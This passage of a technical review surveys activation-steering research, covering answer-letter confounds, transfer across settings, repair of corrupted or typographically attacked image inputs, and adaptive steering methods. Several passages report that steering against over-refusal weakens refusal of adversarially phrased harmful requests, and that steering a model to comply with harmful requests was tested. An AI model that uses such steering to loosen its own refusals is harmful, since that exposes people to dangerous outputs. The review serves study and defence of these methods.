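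Gao and colleagues' main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviour in context as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking food on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. They computed difference-of-means directions from pairs like this one, in which only the context changed. Every prompt used the same answer key, with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected.

We can test a direction that should move answers from "taboo" to "expected" on the question about the chef. With the original key, a successful direction raises C's score relative to A's, whether it affects the judgement or the letter. A new key assigns "expected" to A, "taboo" to B and "normal" to C. The table shows made-up changes in the three scores for two extreme kinds of direction.

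| Kind of direction | A (now "expected") | B (now "taboo") | C (now "normal") | Meaning effect (A − B) | Letter effect (C − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the meaning | +2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Follows the letter | −1 | 0 | +2 | −1 | 3 |

Both directions would score 3 with the original key, but with the new key, the direction that follows the letter makes the model less likely to give the answer the direction was built to promote.

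The real results were closer to the second row. Gao and colleagues tested all six possible keys on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The figures below are averages across the models and three directions, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
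| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Across the six keys, every meaning appears at every letter equally often, so a pure push towards a letter adds nothing to the average meaning effect, and vice versa. The average letter effect is 3.60 and the average meaning effect is 1.02. Their sum, 4.62, is almost exactly the gain with the original key. By this estimate, nearly four-fifths of the apparent success came from the letter.

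Each letter also had its own line in the prompt, so the effect might have followed the line rather than the letter. Gao and colleagues tested this by shuffling the lines and replacing A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In every model, the effect followed the identifier's place in its sequence (C, Z or 3) more than the line. It also shrank a lot when the symbols changed. In Mistral, it fell from about 4.7 with A, B and C to 1.0 with X, Y and Z and 0.3 with numbers, so a large part of it depended on the letters themselves. Qwen was an exception in this larger test, with a larger meaning effect (2.20) than letter effect (1.55).

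This experiment is close to a worst case for steering. The key never changed while Gao and colleagues computed the direction, so each letter always had the same meaning. Panickssery and colleagues avoided this by balancing the letters, as did Tan and colleagues, though balancing didn't remove the problem entirely.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In their main test, Gao and colleagues steered three-quarters of the way through each network, later than most researchers do. They also varied the depth and measured changes in probability. At the halfway point, the meaning effect was about 0.13 and the letter effect 0.07. At three-quarters, they were −0.02 and 0.22. One would expect this if later layers are needed to match the steered judgement to its letter.

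The layer could also explain why another dataset gave the opposite result. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, the steering effect followed the meaning more than the letter with all five new keys, but the team steered at middle layers instead of late ones. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, they steered at the late layers again, and the letter effect was larger in every model except Qwen.

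A component with 15.4% of the direction's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect, and the rest of the direction produced about 1%. Removing that component didn't strengthen the meaning effect. Changing where the direction was measured made a larger difference. When Gao and colleagues took the activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004.

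They also checked whether multiple-choice results predict behaviour in free text. They applied published directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to two Llama 2 models and had three language models rate the answers from 0 to 10. Steering raised the hallucination rating by 1.6 and the sycophancy rating by 1.1 but had no clear effect on refusal. In the multiple-choice test, the refusal direction had produced a large gain, while the sycophancy direction had lowered the preference for sycophantic answers. Selecting directions by multiple-choice score would therefore have kept the refusal direction and discarded the sycophancy one. Tan and colleagues had chosen multiple-choice questions partly because earlier work found that the two kinds of test generally agree.

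### Counterfactual output binding

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) applies a similar test to function vectors. It assigns the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, 0 or 1, then swaps the assignment. If a vector represents something like "give the correct answer", its effect should switch labels too.

Let g₀ be the change that steering causes in the score of label 0 minus the score of label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same change when label 1 is correct. The effect then splits into two parts:

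S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2.

S measures the shift toward the correct answer, and T measures the shift toward label 0 regardless of which answer is correct. A vector that adds 2 to the correct answer's lead gives g₀ = 2 and g₁ = −2, so S = 2 and T = 0. A vector that always adds 2 to label 0's lead gives g₀ = g₁ = 2, so S = 0 and T = 2.

| Model | S | T | g₀ | g₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.315 | −1.094 | −1.41 | −0.78 |
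| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.250 | 0.225 | −0.03 | 0.48 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. In Qwen, steering favoured label 1 under both assignments. In Llama, it had almost no effect when label 0 was correct, and favoured label 0 when label 1 was correct. S was negative in both models, so on average steering worked slightly against the correct answer. Confusion about the task doesn't explain this, because without steering Qwen followed the assignment 93% of the time and Llama 70%. S also became more negative when Shih and colleagues kept only the questions the models could answer under both assignments.

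These vectors were also very long. In the two settings that the team examined in detail, the function vector was 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical difference between activations with and without useful examples. When it was shortened to that typical length, it had almost no effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked about as well as the right one when it was as long as the original. A push that large could easily favour a particular output without activating the computation that normally produces it.

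Behaviour directions don't usually need to be this long. Adding the difference of means once moves an activation by the average natural difference, and Tan and colleagues used at most 1.5 times that. Their answer-letter results show that the problem can occur even at modest lengths, but they don't show that the effects of behaviour directions are as closely tied to labels as those of these function vectors.

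### Side effects under a shift

A direction can keep its intended effect on new prompts but cause side effects that it didn't cause on the old ones. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied this with over-refusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should reduce these refusals without making the model comply with harmful requests.

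One study tested five steering methods, including the difference of means and a probe direction, on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The intended effect carried over to new prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference of means raised compliance with harmless requests from 84% to 92% on the dataset the examples came from, and from 43% to 58% on a different one. Steering had little effect on general knowledge, mathematics and fluency, apart from one optimised method that did serious damage in Qwen. The models still refused most ordinary harmful requests.

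That last result is partly due to how the steering strength was tuned. Goyal and Daumé chose the strength that best balanced accepting harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, using ordinary phrasing for both. The unsteered models were already less reliable at refusing harmful requests written in an unfamiliar, adversarial form, and all five steering methods weakened refusal further in all four models.

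Adding harmful requests with correct refusals to the positive examples didn't solve the problem, because those requests were also phrased in the ordinary way and so couldn't cover the shift. The method that explicitly removed the overlap between needless and justified refusal usually reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it.

This probably happened because the shifted requests produced activations closer to those of harmless requests, so a direction that separates the two kinds of request in ordinary phrasing no longer separated them. The evidence is a plot of the two directions of greatest variation, which might not show a difference along another direction. Whatever the cause, tests on ordinary prompts alone would have given a false impression of safety.

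### New settings in image models

Larger shifts change nearly everything except the concept. Sonthalia and colleagues found that directions in image models carried over to a new setting only about half the time, though the rate varied greatly between concepts.

| Concept change | Above chance within a setting | Above chance between settings |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
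| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Ancient to modern | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Ripe to unripe | 100.0% | 68.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |

The researchers suggest that a direction carries over when the visual evidence for the concept stays the same. A horse has roughly the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, and old age wrinkles both faces and hands, but three fingers and a handwritten 3 look almost nothing alike. By the same reasoning, a wet road and a wet dog probably share fewer visual cues than two sunny scenes do.

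The percentages aren't fully comparable. Attributes such as wetness had only 30 images per value in each setting, compared with 100 for counting and about 151 for animals and objects. The significance threshold was also stricter for concepts with more settings. Smaller samples and stricter thresholds both make a real but weak similarity harder to detect, so some of the failures for "dry to wet" may be false negatives. The overall rate of 52.2% gives more weight to concepts with many settings, and the unweighted average across the ten concepts is about 67%.

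A direction can pass a transfer test and still differ considerably from the direction found in the new setting. In a CLIP model, the direction from digits had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with the changes between individual images of two and three fingers, which counted as a success. The direction from the finger images scored 0.74, partly because the image pairs were imperfect. Dividing 0.26 by 0.74 gives a rough estimate of the cosine between the two average directions, about 0.35, or an angle of 69 degrees. Moving the representation of a two-finger picture all the way to "three" along the digit direction would therefore also move it about 2.7 times as far in irrelevant directions.

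Some models did much better than others. For "two to three", the directions of an image classifier trained on labelled photographs did no better than chance in 8 of the 12 combinations of settings (digits, fingers, dots and spheres), while CLIP's beat chance in all 12. For "clean to dirty", the classifier failed to beat chance in 11 of 12 and CLIP in only one. Among the 46 encoders, those whose directions were more consistent within settings also tended to be more consistent between settings. Consistency within a setting is easy to measure and could therefore help in choosing a model, but it can't establish that a particular direction will transfer.

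Sonthalia and colleagues also used directions from one setting to classify images in another, which worked better in models whose directions were more similar across settings. They first centred the activations on the new setting's average, estimated from five labelled images for each value of the concept, so the classifier did use some data from that setting.

These tests all measured the geometry of the final layer without steering a model, so the effect of adding a direction from another setting is unknown. The irrelevant movement might be harmless if whatever uses the activation ignores it, or it might turn the picture into something else entirely.

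## Tests on corrupted inputs

A blurred photograph or a misspelled prompt raises two questions about steering. Can steering undo the corruption, so that the network responds as it would to the clean input? And does a direction learned on clean inputs, such as one for refusal, still work on corrupted ones? Nearly all the published tests address the first question. In those tests, steering reversed much of the effect of misleading printed words but very little of the effect of heavy noise and blur. (Corrupted training examples, which Anderson and colleagues studied, are a separate problem.)

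### Removing noise and blur

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the first question with ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity. They reported results for shot noise (grain like that in a photograph taken in dim light) and glass blur (similar to a view through frosted glass). They used the second-highest severity because the highest often hid the object. The rest of the procedure, including the exact pairs, was the same as in the watermark test.

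With SigLIP, every method except LAT detected both corruptions with an F1 of at least 0.98, but removing the directions hardly helped. The table gives the steering disparity for noise, then for blur. A disparity of 0 means full recovery, 1 means no recovery, and above 1 means the result was worse than without steering.

| Method | SigLIP | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 1.12 | 2.3 / 1.29 |
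| AurA | 0.96 / 0.81 | 0.94 / 1.18 | 1.0 / 1.04 |
| Difference of means | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 1.15 | 0.97 / 1.03 |
| S&PTopK | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 1.15 | 1.0 / 0.94 |
| Logistic regression | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.13 | 1.1 / 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 / 1.0 | 0.86 / 1.16 | 1.1 / 1.03 |
| LAT | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.4 / 2.67 | 1.1 / 0.98 |

The best disparities with SigLIP were 0.93 for noise and 0.81 for blur, which means steering recovered at most 7% and 19% of the lost accuracy. If noise lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points, for example, a disparity of 0.93 would mean that steering led it to classify seven more images correctly out of every 500. LAT increased the accuracy loss by at least half.

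Results with the other encoders were no more encouraging. PCA recovered 30% of the accuracy that CLIP lost to noise, the best result in the test, but it more than doubled DINOv2's accuracy loss. With CLIP, every method made blurred images harder to classify than without steering.

Zaigrajew and colleagues call PCA's disparity on these images "optimal". Since full recovery would be 0, this can only mean the best of the methods they tested. But AurA did better on blur with SigLIP, and PCA was the worst method on noise with DINOv2.

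### Shared and image-specific shifts

Why would a near-perfect detector repair so little? Suppose corruption moves the activation of image i from h_i to

h_i + c + e_i,

where c is the average shift over all images and e_i is whatever is left over for that image. With exact pairs, the difference of means is c. Subtracting it leaves h_i + e_i, and no single vector can cancel the leftover shifts, because they differ from image to image and average zero.

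To detect the corruption, c only needs to be large compared with the natural variation along it. Suppose noise moves one image by (5, 3) and another by (5, −3). The shared shift c is then (5, 0), so the first number is enough to detect the noise in both images. This shared shift accounts for 74% of the total squared length of the two shifts, but removing it restores no accuracy if the classifier uses only the second number.

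The results fit this account. For most methods, removing the noise or blur direction from clean images did not reduce accuracy, so the classifier apparently made little use of it. The shot-noise directions were also almost identical to the direction for at least one other corruption. On SigLIP, the maximum similarity was 0.97 or more for nearly every method. The other corruption is presumably also a kind of noise, which would mean that the methods easily found a shift common to different kinds of noise, but that removing even this shared shift was not worthwhile.

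A printed word such as "husky" means the same thing on every image, so it pushes the classifier towards the same wrong answer each time, whereas noise doesn't push it towards any particular wrong answer.

Corruption can also destroy information. If cats sit at 1 and dogs at −1 along some direction, and blur moves both to 0, no later edit to the activation can separate them, even one that uses many directions or adapts to each image. But the image may still contain the information and the encoder may lose it, in which case steering an earlier layer could help. Training a new classifier on the corrupted activations would test whether they still contain the information. If the classifier did well, the image-specific shifts would explain why steering failed.

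LAT's poor results may have another cause. Its watermark results suggested that it discards c and keeps the line along which the leftover shifts vary most. With noise, that line may separate one kind of object from another, because noise weakens different features in different pictures. Removing the line lowered scores on clean images by at most 0.6 points, but it may do more harm on corrupted images, where fewer features remain to identify the object.

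Some methods correct the shared shift by addition. *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (2024) moves the final activation h of each test image according to

h → h + γ(μ_clean − μ_test),

where μ_clean is the average over clean images, μ_test is a running average over recent test images, and γ sets the size of the step. Each image keeps its own variation along the direction, which orthogonalisation would erase. The method needs no labels or pairs, but if the recent images contain more dogs than the clean ones did, the correction will also push images away from "dog". The paper uses this step to supplement another adaptation technique, not as a complete repair.

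Adding a fixed vector did help against noise in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026), which tested models that control a robot arm from camera images. When the images contained Gaussian noise, it raised the success rate substantially, and by more than a method that adjusts its steering as the robot moves. The adjusting method was better when the camera angle or the gripper's starting position changed. A second model, LingBot-VA, gained little from steering.

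The paper suggests that the fixed vector worked because noisy and clean activations separated well. That can't be the whole explanation, since they separated just as well in SigLIP. The task may matter more, because a robot arm might need only an object's rough position, which could survive noise better than the detail needed to classify a photograph.

### Misleading printed text

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) also address the first question in *Seeing Through Circuits*. They tried to stop a CLIP model from reading misleading words printed on images by editing the parts of the network that carry the printed word's influence, rather than the final activation.

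They first looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that is enough to produce a behaviour. They ran the model on an image with the word and on the same image without it, then replaced the signals along one connection at a time with those from the image without the word. If a replacement made little difference, they left that connection out of the circuit. They did this for 13 words.

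For each component in the circuit, they rescaled the activations to length 1 and averaged the differences between attacked and clean images. This gave a separate direction v for every patch of the image. They then steered with

h → h − α max(0, s)v, where s = (v·h)/‖v‖².

This removes the component along v only when it points towards the attack. An activation on the other side stays as it was.

The table shows ImageNet results for three ways of adding the text, at settings that cut the attack's success by more than 90%. The disparities are calculated from the published accuracies.

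| Text | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images | Attack success | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 39.1% → 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Small | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 39.4% → 1.6% | 0.36 |
| Frame around the image | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 39.5% → 3.1% | 0.53 |

Steering almost stopped the model from giving the printed word as its answer, but restored only about half to two-thirds of the lost accuracy. On many images, the model must have switched from the printed word to another wrong answer. The side effects were small for two of the layouts, but steering against the frame lowered accuracy on clean images by seven points.

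Random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect, so the choice of components matters. Steering worked even in the early layers, which suggests the word's influence follows identifiable routes from early on. The disparities aren't directly comparable with SwordBench's, because its classifiers had learned to rely on the words.

Żukowska and colleagues also steered with circuits for three kinds of gun in a test with danger-related words inserted into image captions. Steering cut the rate at which the model retrieved manipulated items from 11.7% to about 5%, without reducing its average retrieval score.

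### Small changes that flip an answer

Noise and blur at SwordBench's severity are easy to see. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (September 2026), Jung, Jeong and colleagues studied image changes that are much harder to see, such as a slight shift in exposure. They used vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text.

Even these changes often altered the final answer (an "answer flip"). On science questions, with 15 random exposure shifts per image, the flip rate was 9.6% for GPT-5.5, 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B. Most flips were harmful, and the two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, were right on only about 30% of the flipped images.

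Their method, Flip-Direction Steering, tries to restore the original answer, so it too addresses the first question. It starts from pairs of clean and altered images on which the answer flipped, and subtracts the clean activation from the altered one at the last token of the prompt. It then finds the eight perpendicular directions that capture the most of these differences. The calculation keeps the mean difference, unlike the usual code for LAT, so any shared shift can contribute. If the eight directions are the columns of U, the edit is

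h → h − αUUᵀh,

with α = 0.5 or 1. This weakens or removes the part of the activation that lies in the eight-dimensional subspace.

A gate turns the edit on and off as the model writes its answer, based on the gap in probability between the two most likely next tokens. The gate opens when the gap falls below 0.3, closes when it rises above 0.7, and otherwise stays as it is. The aim is to edit only when the top two tokens are close in probability. When Jung's team compared answers to clean and altered images word by word, 93% of the points where the wording diverged had a gap below 0.3, compared with 12% of other points.

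They scored the method on three groups of images: clean images, altered images that did not flip the answer, and altered images that did. The first two scores are the shares of answers that steering left unchanged, and the third is the share of flipped answers that it restored. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. The table covers exposure shifts and simulated lens smudges, and its last column gives the best rival method's overall score.

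| Model and test | Clean kept | Unflipped kept | Flipped restored | Overall | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science, exposure | 87.4% | 87.9% | 64.5% | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen, robot scenes, exposure | 92.5% | 93.2% | 67.3% | 82.4 | 80.1 |
| Qwen, robot scenes, smudges | 94.1% | 94.0% | 66.3% | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| Gemma, science, exposure | 70.2% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 61.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma, robot scenes, exposure | 88.2% | 87.8% | 55.0% | 73.4 | 72.7 |
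| Gemma, robot scenes, smudges | 87.8% | 86.4% | 56.2% | 73.6 | 69.9 |

The method had the highest overall score in all 18 settings, which also included medical images, blur and compression, and led by 2.8 points on average. This consistency is good evidence of some advantage, but the individual leads are unreliable. Jung and colleagues report that two versions of the subspace that agree to about one part in a million can score several points apart, because tiny numerical changes decide the closest cases. They also chose the layer and strength for each setting on separate validation images, while two of the competing methods used their recommended configurations.

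In the six tests above, two comparison methods that use no examples of the alterations still restored 42% to 66% of flipped answers. Some of the recovery may therefore occur because any disturbance can change an answer that was a close call. The directions also matter, however. In two tests on Gemma, a subspace built from alterations that had not flipped the answer scored 12 and 2 points lower than one built from alterations that had, even though both kinds of alteration moved activations by almost the same distance on average.

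Removing the gate and steering Qwen at every step lowered its overall score on smudged inputs from 82.5 to 73.5 and restored fewer flipped answers.

Whether the method is worth using depends on how common flips are. With Qwen and smudges, it restores 66.3% of flipped answers and changes 6.0% of the others. If a share p of smudged images flip the answer, steering restores more answers than it disturbs only when

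0.663p > 0.060(1 − p),

which means p must be above about 8%. For Gemma and exposure on science questions, the threshold is 38%. Only 15.4% of Qwen's robot images produced any flip, even though the search tried 15 smudges before giving up on an image, so the share for a single smudge must be lower still and could be under 8%. The scores also measure agreement with the original answer, right or wrong. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy.

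For the 255 smudge pairs that flipped Qwen's answer, the best single direction captured 16% to 21% of the squared length of the differences, and the best eight captured about half. The average shift can't capture more than the best single direction does. By this measure, at least 79% of a smudge's effect varied from one image and question to the next, and no fixed vector could cancel that part.

Jung and colleagues tested transfer by taking the subspace from one dataset and type of alteration and applying it to another. They kept the layer and strength already chosen for the new setting, so the test is easier than transferring the whole method unchanged. Across 12 combinations of different datasets, the overall score fell by 0.1 to 6.8 points. For Gemma on science questions, replacing the exposure subspace with the smudge subspace lowered the score only from 61.6 to 61.5. For Qwen, the same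 swap lowered it from 78.3 to 71.5, below the best competing method's 77.8.

Subspaces did not always transfer better within the same dataset. On rotated medical images, Qwen scored 70.7 with the subspace from those images and 70.2 with one from motion blur in robot scenes, but only 60.9 with one from contrast changes in the same medical dataset. The paper acknowledges that it did not find one subspace that works for every alteration.

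Good repair of the alteration again did not come with good detection. An activation's position within the subspace barely distinguished the points where answers diverged (AUC 0.55), and its alignment with the subspace was almost uncorrelated with recovery. Zaigrajew and colleagues found the reverse, with near-perfect detection and almost no repair.

### Using clean directions on corrupted inputs

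There is little evidence on the second question. Apparently, no published study has computed an ordinary behaviour direction from clean inputs and then steered with it on noisy images, misspelled prompts or noisy speech. The closest studies either test classifiers on such inputs or steer on prompts that are reworded but correctly spelled.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) trained a linear probe on clean prompts from 29 datasets and tested it on prompts with one to five changed characters, such as typing and capitalisation errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe that read one late-layer activation at the end of the user's message was fragile to these changes. Even without added errors, accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81% across five model architectures when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training.

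A steering direction can still be useful when a probe along it fails on corrupted inputs. Suppose examples without a concept score 0 along v, examples with it score 2, and the probe's cut-off is 1. If typing errors add 1.5 to every score, the probe will flag everything. But the gap between the two groups is still 2, and adding v still moves an activation from one group towards the other. Orthogonalisation would remove the extra 1.5 along with the concept. The failed cut-off would matter mainly for a method that uses the probe to decide when to steer.

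AUC ignores such a constant shift, so a drop in AUC is more worrying. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used AUC to measure how well activations separate true statements from false ones in four families of language models. When it reworded the statements to be less like the models' training text without changing their meaning, the separation got worse. A truthfulness direction may therefore be less accurate for such statements, though adding the direction can have the same effect even when the classes overlap more.

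The steering test closest to using corrupted inputs gave a more encouraging result. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) steered models to judge an argument by its logic instead of by how plausible it sounds. It computed vectors with one version of the instructions and tested them on other versions, including some paraphrased by GPT-4.5. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama, steering remained about as effective overall, although the best strength varied. But paraphrases are fluent text, so this result may not apply to misspellings, which can break a word into unfamiliar tokens.

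Speech researchers have mostly steered with directions learned from the difficult audio itself, which again addresses the first question. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), for example, tries to stop the speech recogniser Whisper from inventing words when it hears sounds that aren't speech. Its direction is the difference between Whisper's mean activations on recordings that cause invented text and on recordings that don't.

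*SALSA* (2026) explains why directions of this kind are harder to compute for speech. Matched recordings are scarce, and two recordings of the same words can differ in many acoustic details, so their difference contains much more than the intended contrast. *SALSA* therefore trains its steering vectors directly on correct transcriptions, without pairs.

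## Trials of steering methods that adapt to the input

A fixed steering vector changes every activation by the same amount, even though some inputs need a larger change than others and some need none. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that no single strength is best for every prompt, and Tan and colleagues found that one vector can have opposite effects on different questions. Several recent methods therefore compute the strength or direction from the activation itself. MiMiC, the affine method described earlier, does this through its matrix, and Flip-Direction Steering uses a gate to turn its edit on and off. These adaptive methods usually beat a fixed vector, but most trials tested them on the same kind of inputs as the examples used to fit them.

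### The largest strength that stays in range

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, steer as hard as they can without pushing an activation outside the range that is normal for the target behaviour. They define that range by the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from a class's mean in units of the class's own spread. For a class with mean μ and covariance Σ, it is

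d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

In one dimension this distance is |h − μ|/σ, the number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the target class has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the limit is a distance of 2, and the steering vector is 5. The highest permitted value is then 14. An activation at 4 gets a strength of α = 2, and one at 9 gets α = 1. An activation at 16 is too high, so it gets a negative strength, α = −0.4. All three move to 14, so in one dimension the method erases the differences between inputs, much as orthogonalisation does.

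With more dimensions, an activation may be so unusual that no strength brings it within the limit. The method then chooses the strength that brings it closest. Suppose a second coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the vector doesn't change it. An activation at (4, 0) still gets α = 2, but one at (4, 3) gets only 1.2. Unfamiliar inputs might therefore be steered less strongly, which would be a useful safeguard under distribution shift. But the method measures distance only along the main directions of variation, which cover 40% of the variance, so it can't detect a shift in the other directions.

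In practice, the limit is the distance within which 95% of the positive examples fall, and finding α only requires solving a quadratic equation. The vector is the difference of means, applied at every layer where it classifies the examples with an F1 score above 0.7. Vogels and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each method's score is the share of unwanted answers it corrected or, if steering made things worse, the negative of the share of good answers it spoiled. The table shows their results averaged over the models.

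| Method | Score, one-token answers | Score, free text | Perplexity, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed vector, α = 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed vector, α = 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |

MERA, an earlier adaptive method, raises an activation's value along the steering vector to a threshold and leaves higher values unchanged. It generated poor free text, possibly in part because Vogels and colleagues set the threshold using only a dataset of spam messages.

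Some of the advantage over the fixed vectors probably comes from steering harder. In the smaller Gemma model, the adaptive strength averaged 1.5 times the fixed one (α = 1) on refusal, 2.6 times on hallucination and 4 times on short-sighted choices. The lead in score, averaged over the six models, rose in the same order, from 0.02 to 0.20 to 0.47. Raising the fixed strength to 1.5 helped slightly with short-sighted choices but hurt on refusal, so a fixed strength tuned separately for each behaviour would have been a fairer baseline. The test prompts were of the same kind as the examples, so the possible safeguard against unfamiliar inputs remains untested.

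### Deciding when to steer

Limiting the strength doesn't stop a method from steering inputs that need no steering at all. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), first released in December 2025, adds a gate for this. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a logistic classifier at each layer to tell unwanted text, such as toxic sentences, from neutral text. Its output g is between 0 and 1 and scales the edit at every token:

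h → h + gαv.

The classifier learns from the average activation of each sentence, because nobody has labelled which words make a sentence toxic. The same gate can also scale edits other than addition.

The main trial used 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic ones and 32 neutral controls from one dataset, then tested the models on prompts written to provoke toxic text, taken from another dataset. This makes it one of the few trials with a real change of dataset. For each method, the table shows the percentage of toxic output at the strength that gave the least toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%.

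| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

The last three methods also steer selectively. Adding the gate reduced toxicity and hardly changed the MMLU scores. The figures are somewhat inflated for every method, because the researchers chose the steering strengths using the test prompts.

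The gate was also used in an image generator, with a vector that blurs the picture. The vector alone blurred everything. Adding the gate made it blur pictures of the chosen concept (six were tested, including bananas and castles) and leave most others sharp, though the blur usually covered the whole picture rather than just the object.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues note that an uninformative classifier does little harm, because g stays near 0.5 and the method becomes ordinary steering at a lower strength. Under a distribution shift, however, the classifier may be confidently wrong, a problem that steering with a fixed vector avoids because it uses no classifier. Suppose neutral text scores −3 and toxic text scores 3, which gives gates of 0.05 and 0.95. If typing errors add 3 to every score, the gate for neutral text rises to 0.5. If they subtract 3, toxic text gets only about half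 the intended correction.

### Learning the strength

A strength learned from examples can take any size and either sign. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, change each activation by

h → h + (c·h + b)d,

where d is a steering direction of length 1. They take ten prompts with suitable answers and train c and b at every layer to make those answers as probable as possible. The direction and the model's own weights stay fixed.

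Varying the steering strength lets one direction have different effects within a single answer. Hsu and colleagues asked models for two edited versions of a document. With the method, the models wrote a negative first version and a positive second one, and copied the original almost exactly into a third field. A fixed strength could not do this because its sign stays the same throughout the answer.

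The main trial covered 11 tasks, such as solving mathematics problems step by step, translating, and writing code in C++. The prompt did not ask for any of these tasks. The concept directions came from a nonlinear classifier trained on 50 to 200 labelled prompts. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, including for a control with random directions.

| Direction and strength | Llama, 1B | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B | Llama, 70B |
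|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept direction, fixed | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Concept direction, learned | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Random direction, fixed | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| Random direction, learned | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |

With difference-of-means directions, learning the steering strength raised scores by 1.6 to 13.2 points. The gains were largest on complex tasks. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 42% to 76%, while the score for positive sentiment rose only 1.5 points and the score for pompous vocabulary fell almost 5. Hsu and colleagues also trained one constant strength per layer on the same ten answers, but accuracy was lower than with a single strength chosen by trial and error, so the benefit comes from letting the strength depend on the activation.

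DSAS did no better than steering at a fixed strength in this trial. One likely reason is that every test prompt needed steering, so there were no inputs that the gate should have left unsteered.

In Qwen, a random direction with learned strength outperformed a concept direction with fixed strength. Even a direction that changed only one coordinate of the activation worked about as well as a random one. On six tasks, including mathematics, translation and C++, random directions were competitive with concept directions when the strength was learned.

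The formula suggests why, since c determines which information in the activation controls the edit, while d determines only the edit's direction. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, c and b contain 131,104 trained numbers across 32 layers. Almost any direction has some effect on later layers, and training can find a sign and size for the edit at each token and layer that make the right words more likely. The information about the task may therefore be in c. Successful steering with a learned strength doesn't show that d represents the concept, so future studies should include, as a control, a random direction whose strength is trained in the same way.

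The direction still matters for some tasks. For pompous vocabulary, concept directions raised accuracy by 70 points, while random ones raised it by about 7. Concept directions also detected their concepts with an average accuracy of 93% to 97% across layers, compared with 66% to 68% for random ones.

The test prompts for each task came from the same source as the training prompts, but Hsu and colleagues also checked how steering towards one task affected the others. After they steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama to comply with harmful requests, its accuracy on mathematics fell by 82 points, compared with 2 points when the steering strength was fixed. This was the worst case for mathematics, and the other three models lost between 4 and 14 points. But the formula does not limit c·h, so an activation unlike those in the ten training examples can produce a very large strength or one with the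 wrong sign.

### Removing the erratic part of a direction

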